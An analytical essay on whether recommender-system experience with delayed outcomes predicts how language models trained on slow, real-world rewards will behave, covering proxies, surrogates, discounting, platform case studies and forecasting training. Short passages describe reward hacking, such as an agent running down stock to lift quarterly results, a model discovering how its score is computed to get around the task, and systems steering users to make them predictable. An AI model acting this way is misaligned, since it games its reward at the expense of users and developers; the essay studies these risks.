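# Limits of the recommender analogy for training language models on delayed outcomes

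## Recommenders, language models and outcomes that arrive late

A recommender system is software that chooses which existing items (videos, posts, songs, products) to show each user, and in what order. A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, and an agent is a language model that can also act, such as by running code or placing an order. The companies that build these systems often care about results that take a long time to appear. A streaming service wants subscribers to still be listening in two months, and a shopkeeper who asks a language model for advice wants better results this quarter.

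Recommender engineers have dealt with delayed outcomes for more than a decade, mostly by training their systems on signals that arrive sooner than the result they wanted. Developers of language models are now beginning to train on delayed outcomes too. How useful the recommender record is for predicting how this will go depends on how each kind of system learns.

### How a recommender learns

Platforms keep their exact formulas private, but the general design is public knowledge. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A cheap search then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to 500 or so candidates that this user might plausibly like. For each candidate, a larger model estimates the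 probability that the user will click, like, comment, share and so on. Engineers call these actions engagement: what a user does with a single item, including how long they spend on it. A formula adds the estimates up, each with its own weight:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

The system sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order for variety, and shows the top few. It logs what the user does, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the prediction model.

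The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports a set of weights that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in 2023 in a file accompanying Twitter's published code. Taken at face value, a like counted as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 0.2% of a reply. It scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.054, or about 0.11. A more provocative post with a 3% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 1% of a reply scores about 0.30 and ranks higher, though it would get far fewer likes.

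The code that X (formerly Twitter) released for its "For You" feed still uses the same weighted sum (X, 2026). The sum covers fifteen predicted actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land) notes that the documentation omits the weights' values. X adapted its prediction network from the language model Grok-1, so recommenders and language models now share some of their design.

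Nothing in the weighted sum refers to next month. Slow results come in mainly through the people who run the system. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and separated four levels at which a company can be said to maximize something:

- The ranking formula uses predicted clicks and similar estimates.
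- Engineers decide whether to launch a change from experiments that typically run for one or two weeks.
- Teams have goals over six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older or altered version for a long time.
- The company as a whole watches revenue and retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks or months.

A platform can pursue retention while training its ranking model on clicks. Some companies link their ranking more closely to the overall goal. Thorburn and colleagues list Google and LinkedIn among those that have used an algorithm to choose the weights that best serve an overriding goal such as retention.

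### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The developer gives the model a task and samples several answers. A program that checks the result, a human rater, or a second model that imitates human raters scores each answer. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

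In one common form, the adjustment for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is proportional to

(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, r is the answer's reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of the answers sampled for the same prompt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make the answer more likely. If four sampled answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the baseline is 0.5, so training makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, r − b is zero for each and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

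The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes forty steps before anyone scores the result. In the simplest version, every step gets the same credit, including the steps that didn't help.

In a language model, the network is the policy, the rule that picks the system's next action. Its action space, the set of actions available to it, is every text it could write and every tool it can use. In the usual recommender, the network only predicts what users will do, and a formula with weights that people can edit turns those predictions into a choice. The distinction isn't strict, since YouTube and others have tried reinforcement learning in their recommenders. Even so, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) report from Spotify, in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, that the industry almost invariably trains on short-term measures.

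### A podcast after 60 days, a business after 90

Suppose an audio app suggests a podcast to a listener on March 1, and the listener plays an episode that evening. The company wants to know whether the suggestion led to a lasting habit, and it will find out around the end of April. Listening at day 60 is a delayed outcome, a result that becomes known days, months or years after the action it is used to judge. The first play is a proxy, a measure that is available sooner and that the company optimizes in place of the outcome that matters.

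Proxies can be misleading. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. A better proxy might be the number of episodes played in the first week, if past data show that it predicts listening at day 60. A proxy chosen on this kind of statistical evidence is called a surrogate. Medical trials also use surrogates, such as measuring blood pressure because counting heart attacks would take too long.

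Suppose a produce wholesaler asks a language model how to cut waste, and the model advises holding less stock. Within a week less food is spoiling, and the owner rates the advice highly. But some restaurants have received short deliveries, and over the following weeks they order less. After 90 days profit is down. The owner's rating was the proxy, and the quarter's profit was the delayed outcome. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated wholesaler with delays like these in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*.

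Whether training accounts for outcomes on day 60 or day 90 depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts rewards. In standard notation (Szepesvári, 2018), reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With one step per day and γ at 0.9, an hour of listening on day 60 counts for less than 0.2% of an hour today. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about 55%, and profit on day 90 counts for about 40% of profit today. Maystre and colleagues mention two earlier recommenders with γ at 0.4 and 0.9 and one recommendation per step. At 0.4, a reward five recommendations later counts for about 1% of an immediate one. For a language model, the horizon is usually the end of the answer, because the training episode ends there.

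A long horizon makes credit assignment difficult, because it is hard to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later outcome. The listener who still plays the podcast in April may owe the habit to the first suggestion, to a reminder two weeks later, or to a playlist that came before either. Maystre and colleagues add that the first suggestion may be worth making only if the app will bring the show up again. The effect of any one suggestion is also tiny relative to the ordinary variation in how people listen. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring it to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health.

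The wholesaler's case is no easier, because profit also depends on the weather, suppliers and dozens of other decisions, and the owner may have followed only half the advice. Another problem is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without delivering what it was meant to measure. An agent rewarded on quarterly results could sell down the stock and neglect customers who won't leave until month four. To discourage this, Bansal and colleagues deduct an estimate of lost future orders from their closing figure.

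### The proposal to train on results in the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for taking on these difficulties. David Silver led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that models are running out of high-quality human text to learn from, and that human judgement limits what training can achieve. For example, if an expert decides whether a health assistant's advice is good before anyone has followed it, the model can never learn to give advice that the expert underrates.

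Silver and Sutton would replace that prejudgement with what they call grounded rewards, signals that come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results, and a science agent's could be measured carbon dioxide levels. People could still provide feedback. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which Silver and Sutton think is a better signal than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Agents would learn from continuous streams of experience over months or years, and would sometimes take steps that look bad in the short run because they lead to better results later.

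Their main evidence comes from mathematics, where an automatic checker can verify a formal proof at once, whereas a business reports its profit only once a quarter. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against such a checker.

Silver and Sutton also list signals that could serve as rewards, including profit, sales, visits and likes. Recommender companies have worked with several of these for years. Silver and Sutton see the danger in optimizing any single number, so they propose a second network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and that adjusts when the user expresses satisfaction or concern. They think this would let people correct a bad reward step by step, though they concede it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The design seems sensible, but it again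 relies on fast human feedback, this time to decide how the slow signals are used. A user may be pleased in week two, before the slow outcome is known, much as the wholesaler was pleased with less waste.

### The analogy as an argument

Spelled out, the inference from recommenders to language models has four premises.

1. Builders of recommenders wanted outcomes that took weeks or months to appear.
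2. Those outcomes were noisy and hard to attribute, so the builders optimized fast proxies and checked them against the slow outcomes from time to time.
3. This improved the proxies and, to a degree, the outcomes, but it also favored material that drew clicks and that people did not value.
4. Builders of language models want slow outcomes too, and they resemble recommender builders in whatever respects produced those results.

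The conclusion is that builders of language models will get similar results. The first two premises are documented. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth, which people who cite social media as a warning about AI seldom argue for.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the warning in *Human Compatible* (2019). Feed algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", Russell writes in a line that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, but they directly influence billions of people. An algorithm built to maximize clicks can show people what they like. Russell argues that it gets more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with more extreme politics are easier to predict. The passage ends with "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." This claim is stronger than the conclusion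 above because it treats what recommenders have done so far as the mild case. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the general problem, in which a highly competent machine pursues a fixed objective but people cannot fully specify what they want.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has drawn the same comparison but describes a different mechanism, which doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he calls social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" because they serve people's short-term preferences so well that they override the long-term ones.

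If recommenders go wrong because they are short-sighted, as Altman's account suggests, then training on what happens after 60 or 90 days looks like part of the solution. On Russell's account it could make things worse, because a policy that earns reward over months can gain more by changing the person who supplies it. A ranker that scores each item only by its predicted clicks gets no credit for making the user more predictable later, whereas a long-horizon policy would. Engineers who tune the ranker's weights for retention might still select for this effect without intending it. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts Russell's mechanism in principle but doubts that it operates today. It suggests that any gain from altering people's preferences would be lost in noise and be far smaller than the gain from showing them what they already want.

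There are six places where the likeness between the two kinds of builder could fail:

1. A recommender helps to bring about an influenceable outcome such as a user's return, whereas a model that forecasts an election is scored on an exogenous outcome, one that its own output does not affect.
2. A recommender can only choose and order items from a catalogue, while a language model can write anything and an agent can spend money or send messages.
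3. Outside creators make most of what a recommender shows and can tailor it to the ranking formula, but a language model writes its own answers.
4. A large platform logs responses from hundreds of millions of people, and a business produces one profit figure a quarter.
5. A click predictor has no grasp of why a number goes up, whereas a capable language model may work out how its score is calculated and look for ways around the task.
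6. Advertising pays many platforms for their users' time, while a developer that sells subscriptions or finished work may earn more when the customer gets done sooner.

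## What recommenders did when the outcome was slow

Platforms set goals at four levels, from the ranking formula to the company as a whole, and these levels differ in what they measure and how long the measurement takes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the formula typically uses predicted clicks, a launch test typically measures changes in clicks and in posts seen, and a holdout comparison typically measures changes in the number of daily users. An engineer's changes could pass every launch test while slowly driving people away, and only the holdout would reveal it.

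### When the short test and the long test disagreed

In the clearest case, Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the ranking formula that raise or lower a post for reasons other than predicted engagement. The most important terms demoted clickbait and links to ad farms, sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, these users were more active by most measures than users with the full set and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a leaked 2019 document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't give the size of the later drop.

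A team that judged the demotions by a two-week test would probably have scrapped them. The later reversal seems more likely to have come from users learning slowly than from publishers changing what they posted. One disappointing click has little effect on a person, but after enough of them the person expects less of the feed and opens it less often. Publishers can't easily explain the reversal, because they can't tell which readers are in the test group, and both groups draw on the same supply of posts. The two versions of the feed may also have become more different over time, if Facebook kept adding demotions that the test group never received.

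The opposite happened at YouTube. Around 2015 its engineers noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos spreading on people's homepages and demoted them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an account by Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommender there, in which watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the level in a holdout by three months. Goodrow's later post on YouTube's blog, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), mentions only a rise of 0.5% over two and a half months. Both accounts end with higher watch time. The 0.5% is a fall in one and a rise in the other, which may be a coincidence or an error in retelling.

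Both stories suit the company, because in each the responsible choice turned out to be good for business. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper generally believed that many kinds of quality term raise long-term retention, but the paper doesn't report how many launches looked good early and bad late. So reversals do happen, among changes that affected usage by around half a percent, but how often is unknown.

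Clickbait is a natural place to look for posts that people engage with but later say they dislike, because it promises more than it delivers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were more likely to rate the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" than the average post.

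The conflict between appeal and quality is hard to measure from the posts a feed shows. Suppose that the two are unrelated across all posts, and that the feed shows a post only if their sum is high enough. A poor post then has to be very appealing to appear, and a dull one has to be very good, so appeal and quality look negatively correlated among the posts shown. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, although the workshop's participants felt they had enough other evidence to believe that the conflict is real.

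### YouTube changes its measure

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time was another change that brought a short-term loss, but the long-term gain people often attribute to it is less well supported. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced the switch in March of that year, and compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. According to Goodrow's 2021 post, views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues cite that post as evidence of a long-term increase in retention, but it contains no retention figure.

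The rise in watch time was also immediate, as YouTube reported in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, also from 2012. Business Insider adds that as many people visited the site as before, and that by May the average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. The two measures that disagreed were therefore both visible from the first day, and YouTube's staff had to judge which was closer to what viewers valued. They also lengthened the horizon a little, replacing a system that looked only for the next click with one that favored videos that led to more viewing over the rest of a session.

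Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube were attacking watch time, and that the company was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. Two years later, according to Goodrow's post, YouTube was asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counting the time as "valued watchtime" only if they gave it four or five. A model trained on those ratings estimated how everyone else would have answered. More recently, Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land that the aim is long-term user value, judged by whether people return and feel the service gave them value, and that no single metric is a good indicator of it.

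Other companies have moved in the same direction. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, even though one reported that its models' predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. Meta (2026) describes adding viewers' opinions of its Reels videos, such as whether a video matched their interests, to the usual watch time and likes. Workshop participants also had a rule of thumb that ordinary engagement signals matter more for retention when they take more effort or intent. For example, a long comment counts for more than a short one, and bookmarking a post or following its author is a better sign than a like.

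### Forecasting the slow outcome from early signals

Rules of thumb rely heavily on judgment. Engineers would rather set the weights by their measured effect on retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each has to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Records of past use cover far more combinations, but they are harder to interpret because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that also affect whether they stay.

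Surrogates are a compromise between the two. The method goes like this:

1. Choose signals that arrive early, such as the number of episodes a listener plays in the first week. Call them S.
2. Take old records in which the delayed outcome has already arrived, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from S. Call its prediction h(S).
3. Give a new policy to a random group of users for a short time, and record S for them and for a control group on the old policy.
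4. Average h(S) in each group and take the difference.

estimated effect on the outcome = average h(S) under the new policy − average h(S) under the old policy

The engineer doesn't have to wait until day 60 for the answer, but has to assume that the policy affects the outcome only through the signals in S. If two otherwise similar listeners had identical first weeks, their chances of staying must be the same whichever policy produced those weeks. The relationship between the signals and the outcome must also be the same now as it was in the old records.

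The assumption fails in this invented example. An app has 1,000 new podcast listeners. In the old records, 300 out of every 1,000 play at least five episodes in the first week, and 60% of those are still listening at day 60, compared with 20% of the other 700. The app then turns on autoplay, and 200 of the less keen listeners reach five episodes because they don't press stop.

| | Old version | Forecast with autoplay | Result with autoplay |
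|---|---|---|---|
| Play five or more episodes in week one | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, still listening at day 60 | 180 (60%) | 300 (60%) | 198 (40%) |
| Play fewer than five | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, still listening at day 60 | 140 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 90 (18%) |
| Total still listening at day 60 | 320 | 400 | 288 |

The forecast rises by a quarter while the real number falls by a tenth. Part of the error comes from the 200 extra listeners. Playing five episodes used to indicate keenness, but autoplay raised their count without making them keener, so they still stay at the old 20% rate. That alone would have left the total at 320. The example also assumes that autoplay annoys people, and that one in ten of those who would have stayed leaves because of it. The forecast misses this effect because a count of episodes doesn't measure annoyance.

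A random holdout that lasted until day 60 would reveal the mistake. Without one, a company that tries a hundred changes and keeps those with the best forecasts will tend to keep changes like autoplay, which easily inflate the signal. The more changes it tries, the more of these it will find.

Instagram's engineers had a related problem with notifications. They chose which ones to send using a model that predicted click-through, the chance that a person taps the notification. Taps predicted visits well enough but were a poor guide to which visits the notifications caused, since someone who opens the app every morning is likely to tap but would have opened it anyway. Meta (2022) describes replacing that model with one that estimates the incremental effect, which is how much difference the notification makes. Instagram could then send substantially fewer notifications than under the click-through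 model, with no decline in engagement.

### Google's return visits

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough public attempt to build surrogates for a feed. The researchers worked on an unnamed Google platform with billions of users and wanted people who rarely visited to start visiting often.

Of 2 million infrequent visitors, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors after five months, and the median time for those who did was 14 weeks. Wang and colleagues divided 20 weeks of logs into two-week periods and trained a model to predict, from behavior in the first two periods, who would be visiting often at the end. The candidate predictors included how many different topics a person watched, how often they finished videos, how often they rewatched something and how soon they came back to the homepage.

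The model scored 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who went on to visit often above one who didn't. When the researchers compared only people with similar amounts of activity at the start, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.63. That is modestly better than guessing, but it could still be useful on a platform this large.

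Two signals kept coming out near the top, and Wang and colleagues built each into the reward of a recommender that already used reinforcement learning. One was the variety of topics a person watched, measured by entropy, which is about 0.69 for someone who divides their viewing evenly between two topics and 1.61 for an even split among five. If a person watched a recommended item, the system multiplied the usual reward by

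exp[5 × (entropy with this item − entropy without it)]

An item that raised entropy by 0.05 therefore received about 28% more reward than usual. The second signal was a quick return to the homepage. The best-performing version multiplied the reward by eleven if a person watched the recommended item, came back within a set time, and then watched something properly.

Both versions did well in live tests. With the variety reward, a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting both rose, and the gap over the ordinary system widened during the test. With the homepage reward, people visited more often, and most of the increase came from infrequent visitors, whom the researchers had hoped to reach. But the variety test used that proxy instead of measuring the five-month change that the surrogate was meant to predict. The homepage surrogate is already a kind of return visit, so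 the increase in visits is only mild evidence about habits months later.

Wang and colleagues argue that a signal is more likely to cause the outcome if it predicts well across many samples of users. That seems to claim too much, because a person who is becoming fond of a service will watch more topics and return sooner in any sample, even if neither behavior causes the fondness. The widening gap in the live test is better evidence because the researchers assigned the two systems at random.

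### Asking people whether they will come back

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, although several platforms had told them privately that some of their own survey models were correlated with retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provided some public evidence. The researchers, who work at Meta, asked people right after a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.

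A model using a person's recent activity predicted whether they would return the next day with 78% accuracy. Adding their answer to the new question raised accuracy to 83%. Answers to two better-known questions, whether the video was worth the person's time and whether it matched their interests, did not significantly improve the predictions. The new question improved the ranking of users most for people with little history on the platform, whose clicks and likes provide the least information.

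Most people never see a survey, so Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict the answer. The ranking system promoted videos when the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, demoted them when it was below 0.38, and left the rest alone. In a 14-day randomized test, taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content fell by 1.4%. Sessions per user, the measure of retention, rose by 0.030% (±0.026%).

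That is one extra session in about 3,300, and the true figure could be close to zero. The gain may still be worth having on a platform with billions of sessions, but the effect on "not interested" was nearly 90 times larger. The effect weakens at each step because the system acts on a predicted answer, the answer only partly reflects what the person will do, and a single video is a small part of anyone's reason for opening an app.

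The timescale is also shorter than the phrase "long-term user value" in the paper's subtitle implies. Next-day return is a fast measure, and two weeks is the length of an ordinary launch test. By the time the paper appeared in a conference's proceedings in May 2026, Bakhshi and colleagues had toned down the abstract to refer to "short-horizon retention outcomes". Neither the Google nor the Meta work has yet publicly shown that a surrogate improved the slow outcome it stood in for, measured when that outcome was due.

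### Ranking by engagement does keep people using the service

Despite clickbait, optimizing fast signals has worked overall, at least for what the companies wanted. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they keep some users on a roughly chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Those users spend much less time on the service and are less likely to keep coming back, and the difference lasts for months or years.

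The public numbers point the same way:

- In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.
- In experiments during the 2020 US election, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.
- Users in a chronological holdout that Twitter had kept since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts per day, according to a 2022 paper.

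These tests compare a chronological feed with everything the company had built, including its quality terms, so they don't isolate the effect of predicting clicks. The public figures also measure use rather than retention, though the two are related. Still, a difference of 10% or 20% is far larger than the fractions of a percent in the clickbait and tabloid cases. Most of the gain came from fast proxies, with slow checks making small corrections to them.

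In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 8% more posts that the company classed as marginally abusive. This is probably because the ranked feeds included terms to demote such material. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an internal report on Facebook's 2018 test, or a very similar one from the same year. In that report, people without the usual ranking engaged less and hid 50% more posts, but Facebook earned more money from them.

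### Well-being and polarization

Randomized tests of whether this optimizing harmed the people who used the services have mostly found small effects or none. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts broad outcomes, such as well-being or political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) after one to six months. A shift of 0.05 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

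In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interaction. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a holdout group that had gone six months without it. When Instagram tried hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but well-being didn't measurably change. In the 2020 election experiments, researchers working with Meta tried chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts and feeds with less from like-minded sources, and none measurably changed polarization. Staff at one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". They could reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but raising general well-being was much harder.

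More recent experiments have found some effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) worked without the platforms' cooperation by recruiting 9,386 people who agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, across a US presidential election, a control group saw the normal feeds and five other groups each saw a different version. One version promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. The other three favored political posts likely to interest both parties, showed posts that broke political stereotypes, or added news from reputable sources.

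Averaged over all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run US increase of about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction, though small in standard deviations, offset about two and a half years of that increase. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

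The polarization result is significant at the 5% level, but it deserves some caution because polarization was one of ten outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. Stray and colleagues point to a similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues, who demoted polarizing posts on X for ten days and saw a shift of 2.1 points. Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in how warmly people felt toward each party. What a feed promotes probably matters more than whether it has an algorithm. The positive results partly support Russell's claim that recommenders profit by changing people. They show that reordering a feed can shift attitudes slightly, but not that any platform's ranking learned to do so because it increased clicks.

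In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect, and few people would have predicted that it was harmful. They used a similar extension to hide posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that someone might leave the discussion. After six weeks, people with filtered feeds had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms on either measure was 12 percentage points higher. Hiding random posts at the same rate had no such effect. The treated group also felt lonelier. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hostile posts often come from people and political communities a user cares about, so hiding them cuts the user off.

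With 664 participants, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.05 to 0.25. Stray and colleagues tested five versions of a feed, including one that demoted toxic posts without hiding them, and found no effect on well-being across the five taken together. I would wait for a replication before building policy on the result, but it is a reason not to assume that an obviously better feed makes people feel better.

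### Why a null result is weak evidence here

A test that finds no significant effect rules out only effects large enough for it to detect, and reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes more than 6,000 people in each group. For comparison, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two experiments in which people left Facebook for several weeks and their well-being improved by 0.09 and 0.06 standard deviations. A study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges found that mental health worsened by 0.085. A ranking change with an effect of 0.04 would therefore matter around half as much as quitting Facebook, and most of the experiments would have missed it.

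The experiments also change one person's feed while leaving everyone else's alone. A user with a calmer feed still has friends who are angry about what they saw, and the people who write posts still write for the old ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues note that publishers report being sensitive to ranking in ways these tests can't capture. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their extension did, partly because it would change everyone's feed and partly because the extension couldn't reach people's phones. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

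A small average effect can also hide a large effect on some users. A 1% change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and diet videos that most people ignore could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. In the toxicity experiment, the harm was about 0.2 standard deviations among heavy users of X and close to zero among heavy users of Reddit. Nearly all these tests last for months and involve adults who had already used the services for years, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a decade of ranked feeds or of growing up with them.

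### What to expect if the likeness holds

If builders of language models resemble builders of recommenders in the respects that produced these results, the safest prediction is that fast proxies will work. A developer who trains on quick ratings and occasionally checks them against slower results should see more use of the product than one who doesn't, possibly by 10% or more. Later refinements should add fractions of a percent. If a developer trained on fast signals for a year and users were no more likely to stay than those in a holdout, that would count against the analogy.

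Some changes will probably look good in the first month and bad three months to two years later. These are most likely where the output makes a strong first impression but disappoints in use, like the advice that pleased the wholesaler before the restaurants began to leave. The recommender cases give no basis for estimating how common this will be, but they suggest that two-week tests won't find it.

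Gains in the delayed outcome should be smaller than gains in the surrogate, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred. If a developer reports that training on a surrogate raised it by 3%, the delayed outcome probably moved by much less, and there is some chance that it moved the other way. The error should be worst for behavior unlike anything in the records the developer used to fit the surrogate.

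Developers should also expect to replace their first outcome measure. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, then by watch time, and by 2019 it was looking for something better. I put less weight on this point because it rests mainly on one company's history.

Any single change in training will probably move users' well-being or political attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over a few months. Most developers won't be able to detect a shift that small, and the toxicity result suggests that they may also guess its direction wrong.

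## Whether the model can affect the outcome it is scored on

An app's suggestions affect whether a listener is still playing a podcast 60 days later, so the listening is an influenceable outcome. An election result is exogenous because it doesn't depend on what a language model predicted during training. The recommender analogy treats the two alike because both arrive late, but a developer has to wait only for the listening, because only that outcome can change with the system's output.

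### What an archive can score

Suppose an archive holds the question "Will the central bank raise interest rates by June?", the news up to March, and the answer, which was yes. A developer can show a model that news today and ask for a probability. Whether the model replies 30% or 90%, the developer can score the reply immediately and reuse the question to score many replies from later models.

The audio app's archive is less useful. It may show that a listener who got a cooking show was still playing it at day 60, but not what the same listener would have done with a history show. To evaluate a new policy that prefers the history show, the company needs either a new 60-day trial or an assumption about cause and effect. It might assume that the listener would have responded like similar listeners who did get the history show, but this assumption fails if the app mostly suggested history to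 people who already loved it.

In symbols, training on an exogenous outcome means

maximize E[S(p, y)], with (x, y) from the archive and p from π(· | x)

Here x is what people knew at the time, p is the model's forecast, y is what happened, S is the score, and E is the average over questions and forecasts. Training on an influenceable outcome means

maximize E[r(y)], with x from the users, a from π(· | x), and y from P(· | x, a)

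where a is the action and r is the reward. In the forecasting formula, y stays the same whatever the model does. In the other, y comes after the action and depends on it, so a new policy produces outcomes that no archive contains.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that a model whose predictions affect the world can reduce its error by predicting existing behavior better, which they call learning, or by making behavior easier to predict, which they call steering. A recommender can do both, because displaying a video prominently makes the predicted click more likely. Steering is the mechanism Russell warned about, and a model that trains only on settled elections gets no reward for it.

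### Training on questions that have already been settled

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a forecaster on an archive in this way:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated a yes-or-no question about an event due days or weeks later.
2. A separate language model, the resolver, read later sources and recorded whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, and training didn't change it. The researchers dropped questions that it couldn't settle with high confidence.
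3. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, read only material from before the cutoff, reasoned in text and gave a probability. It did this four times for each question.
4. Each forecast p earned ln p if the event had happened and ln(1 − p) if it had not. The average of the four rewards served as the baseline.

The 5,120 training questions had cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025, and all their answers were known before training began. Although the outcomes came after the cutoffs, training therefore involved no waiting for them.

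The reward in step 4 is the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest average score only by reporting the true probability. The table shows four forecasts of an event whose true chance is 0.7.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
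| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

On any single question, another forecast can score higher than the honest one. If these four forecasts were one group and the event happened, the baseline would be −0.42, and training would favor 0.9 most strongly, with an advantage (reward minus baseline) of +0.31. But in the three cases out of ten where the event doesn't happen, the advantage of 0.9 is −1.02. Over many such questions, 0.9 has an average advantage of −0.09, and the honest forecast of 0.7 has an average advantage of +0.06.

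But many training systems also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division can shift the forecast that training favors away from the true probability. In the example above, the rewards vary much more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The 0.9 forecast then has an average advantage of about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the honest forecast. Turtel and colleagues did not use this division.

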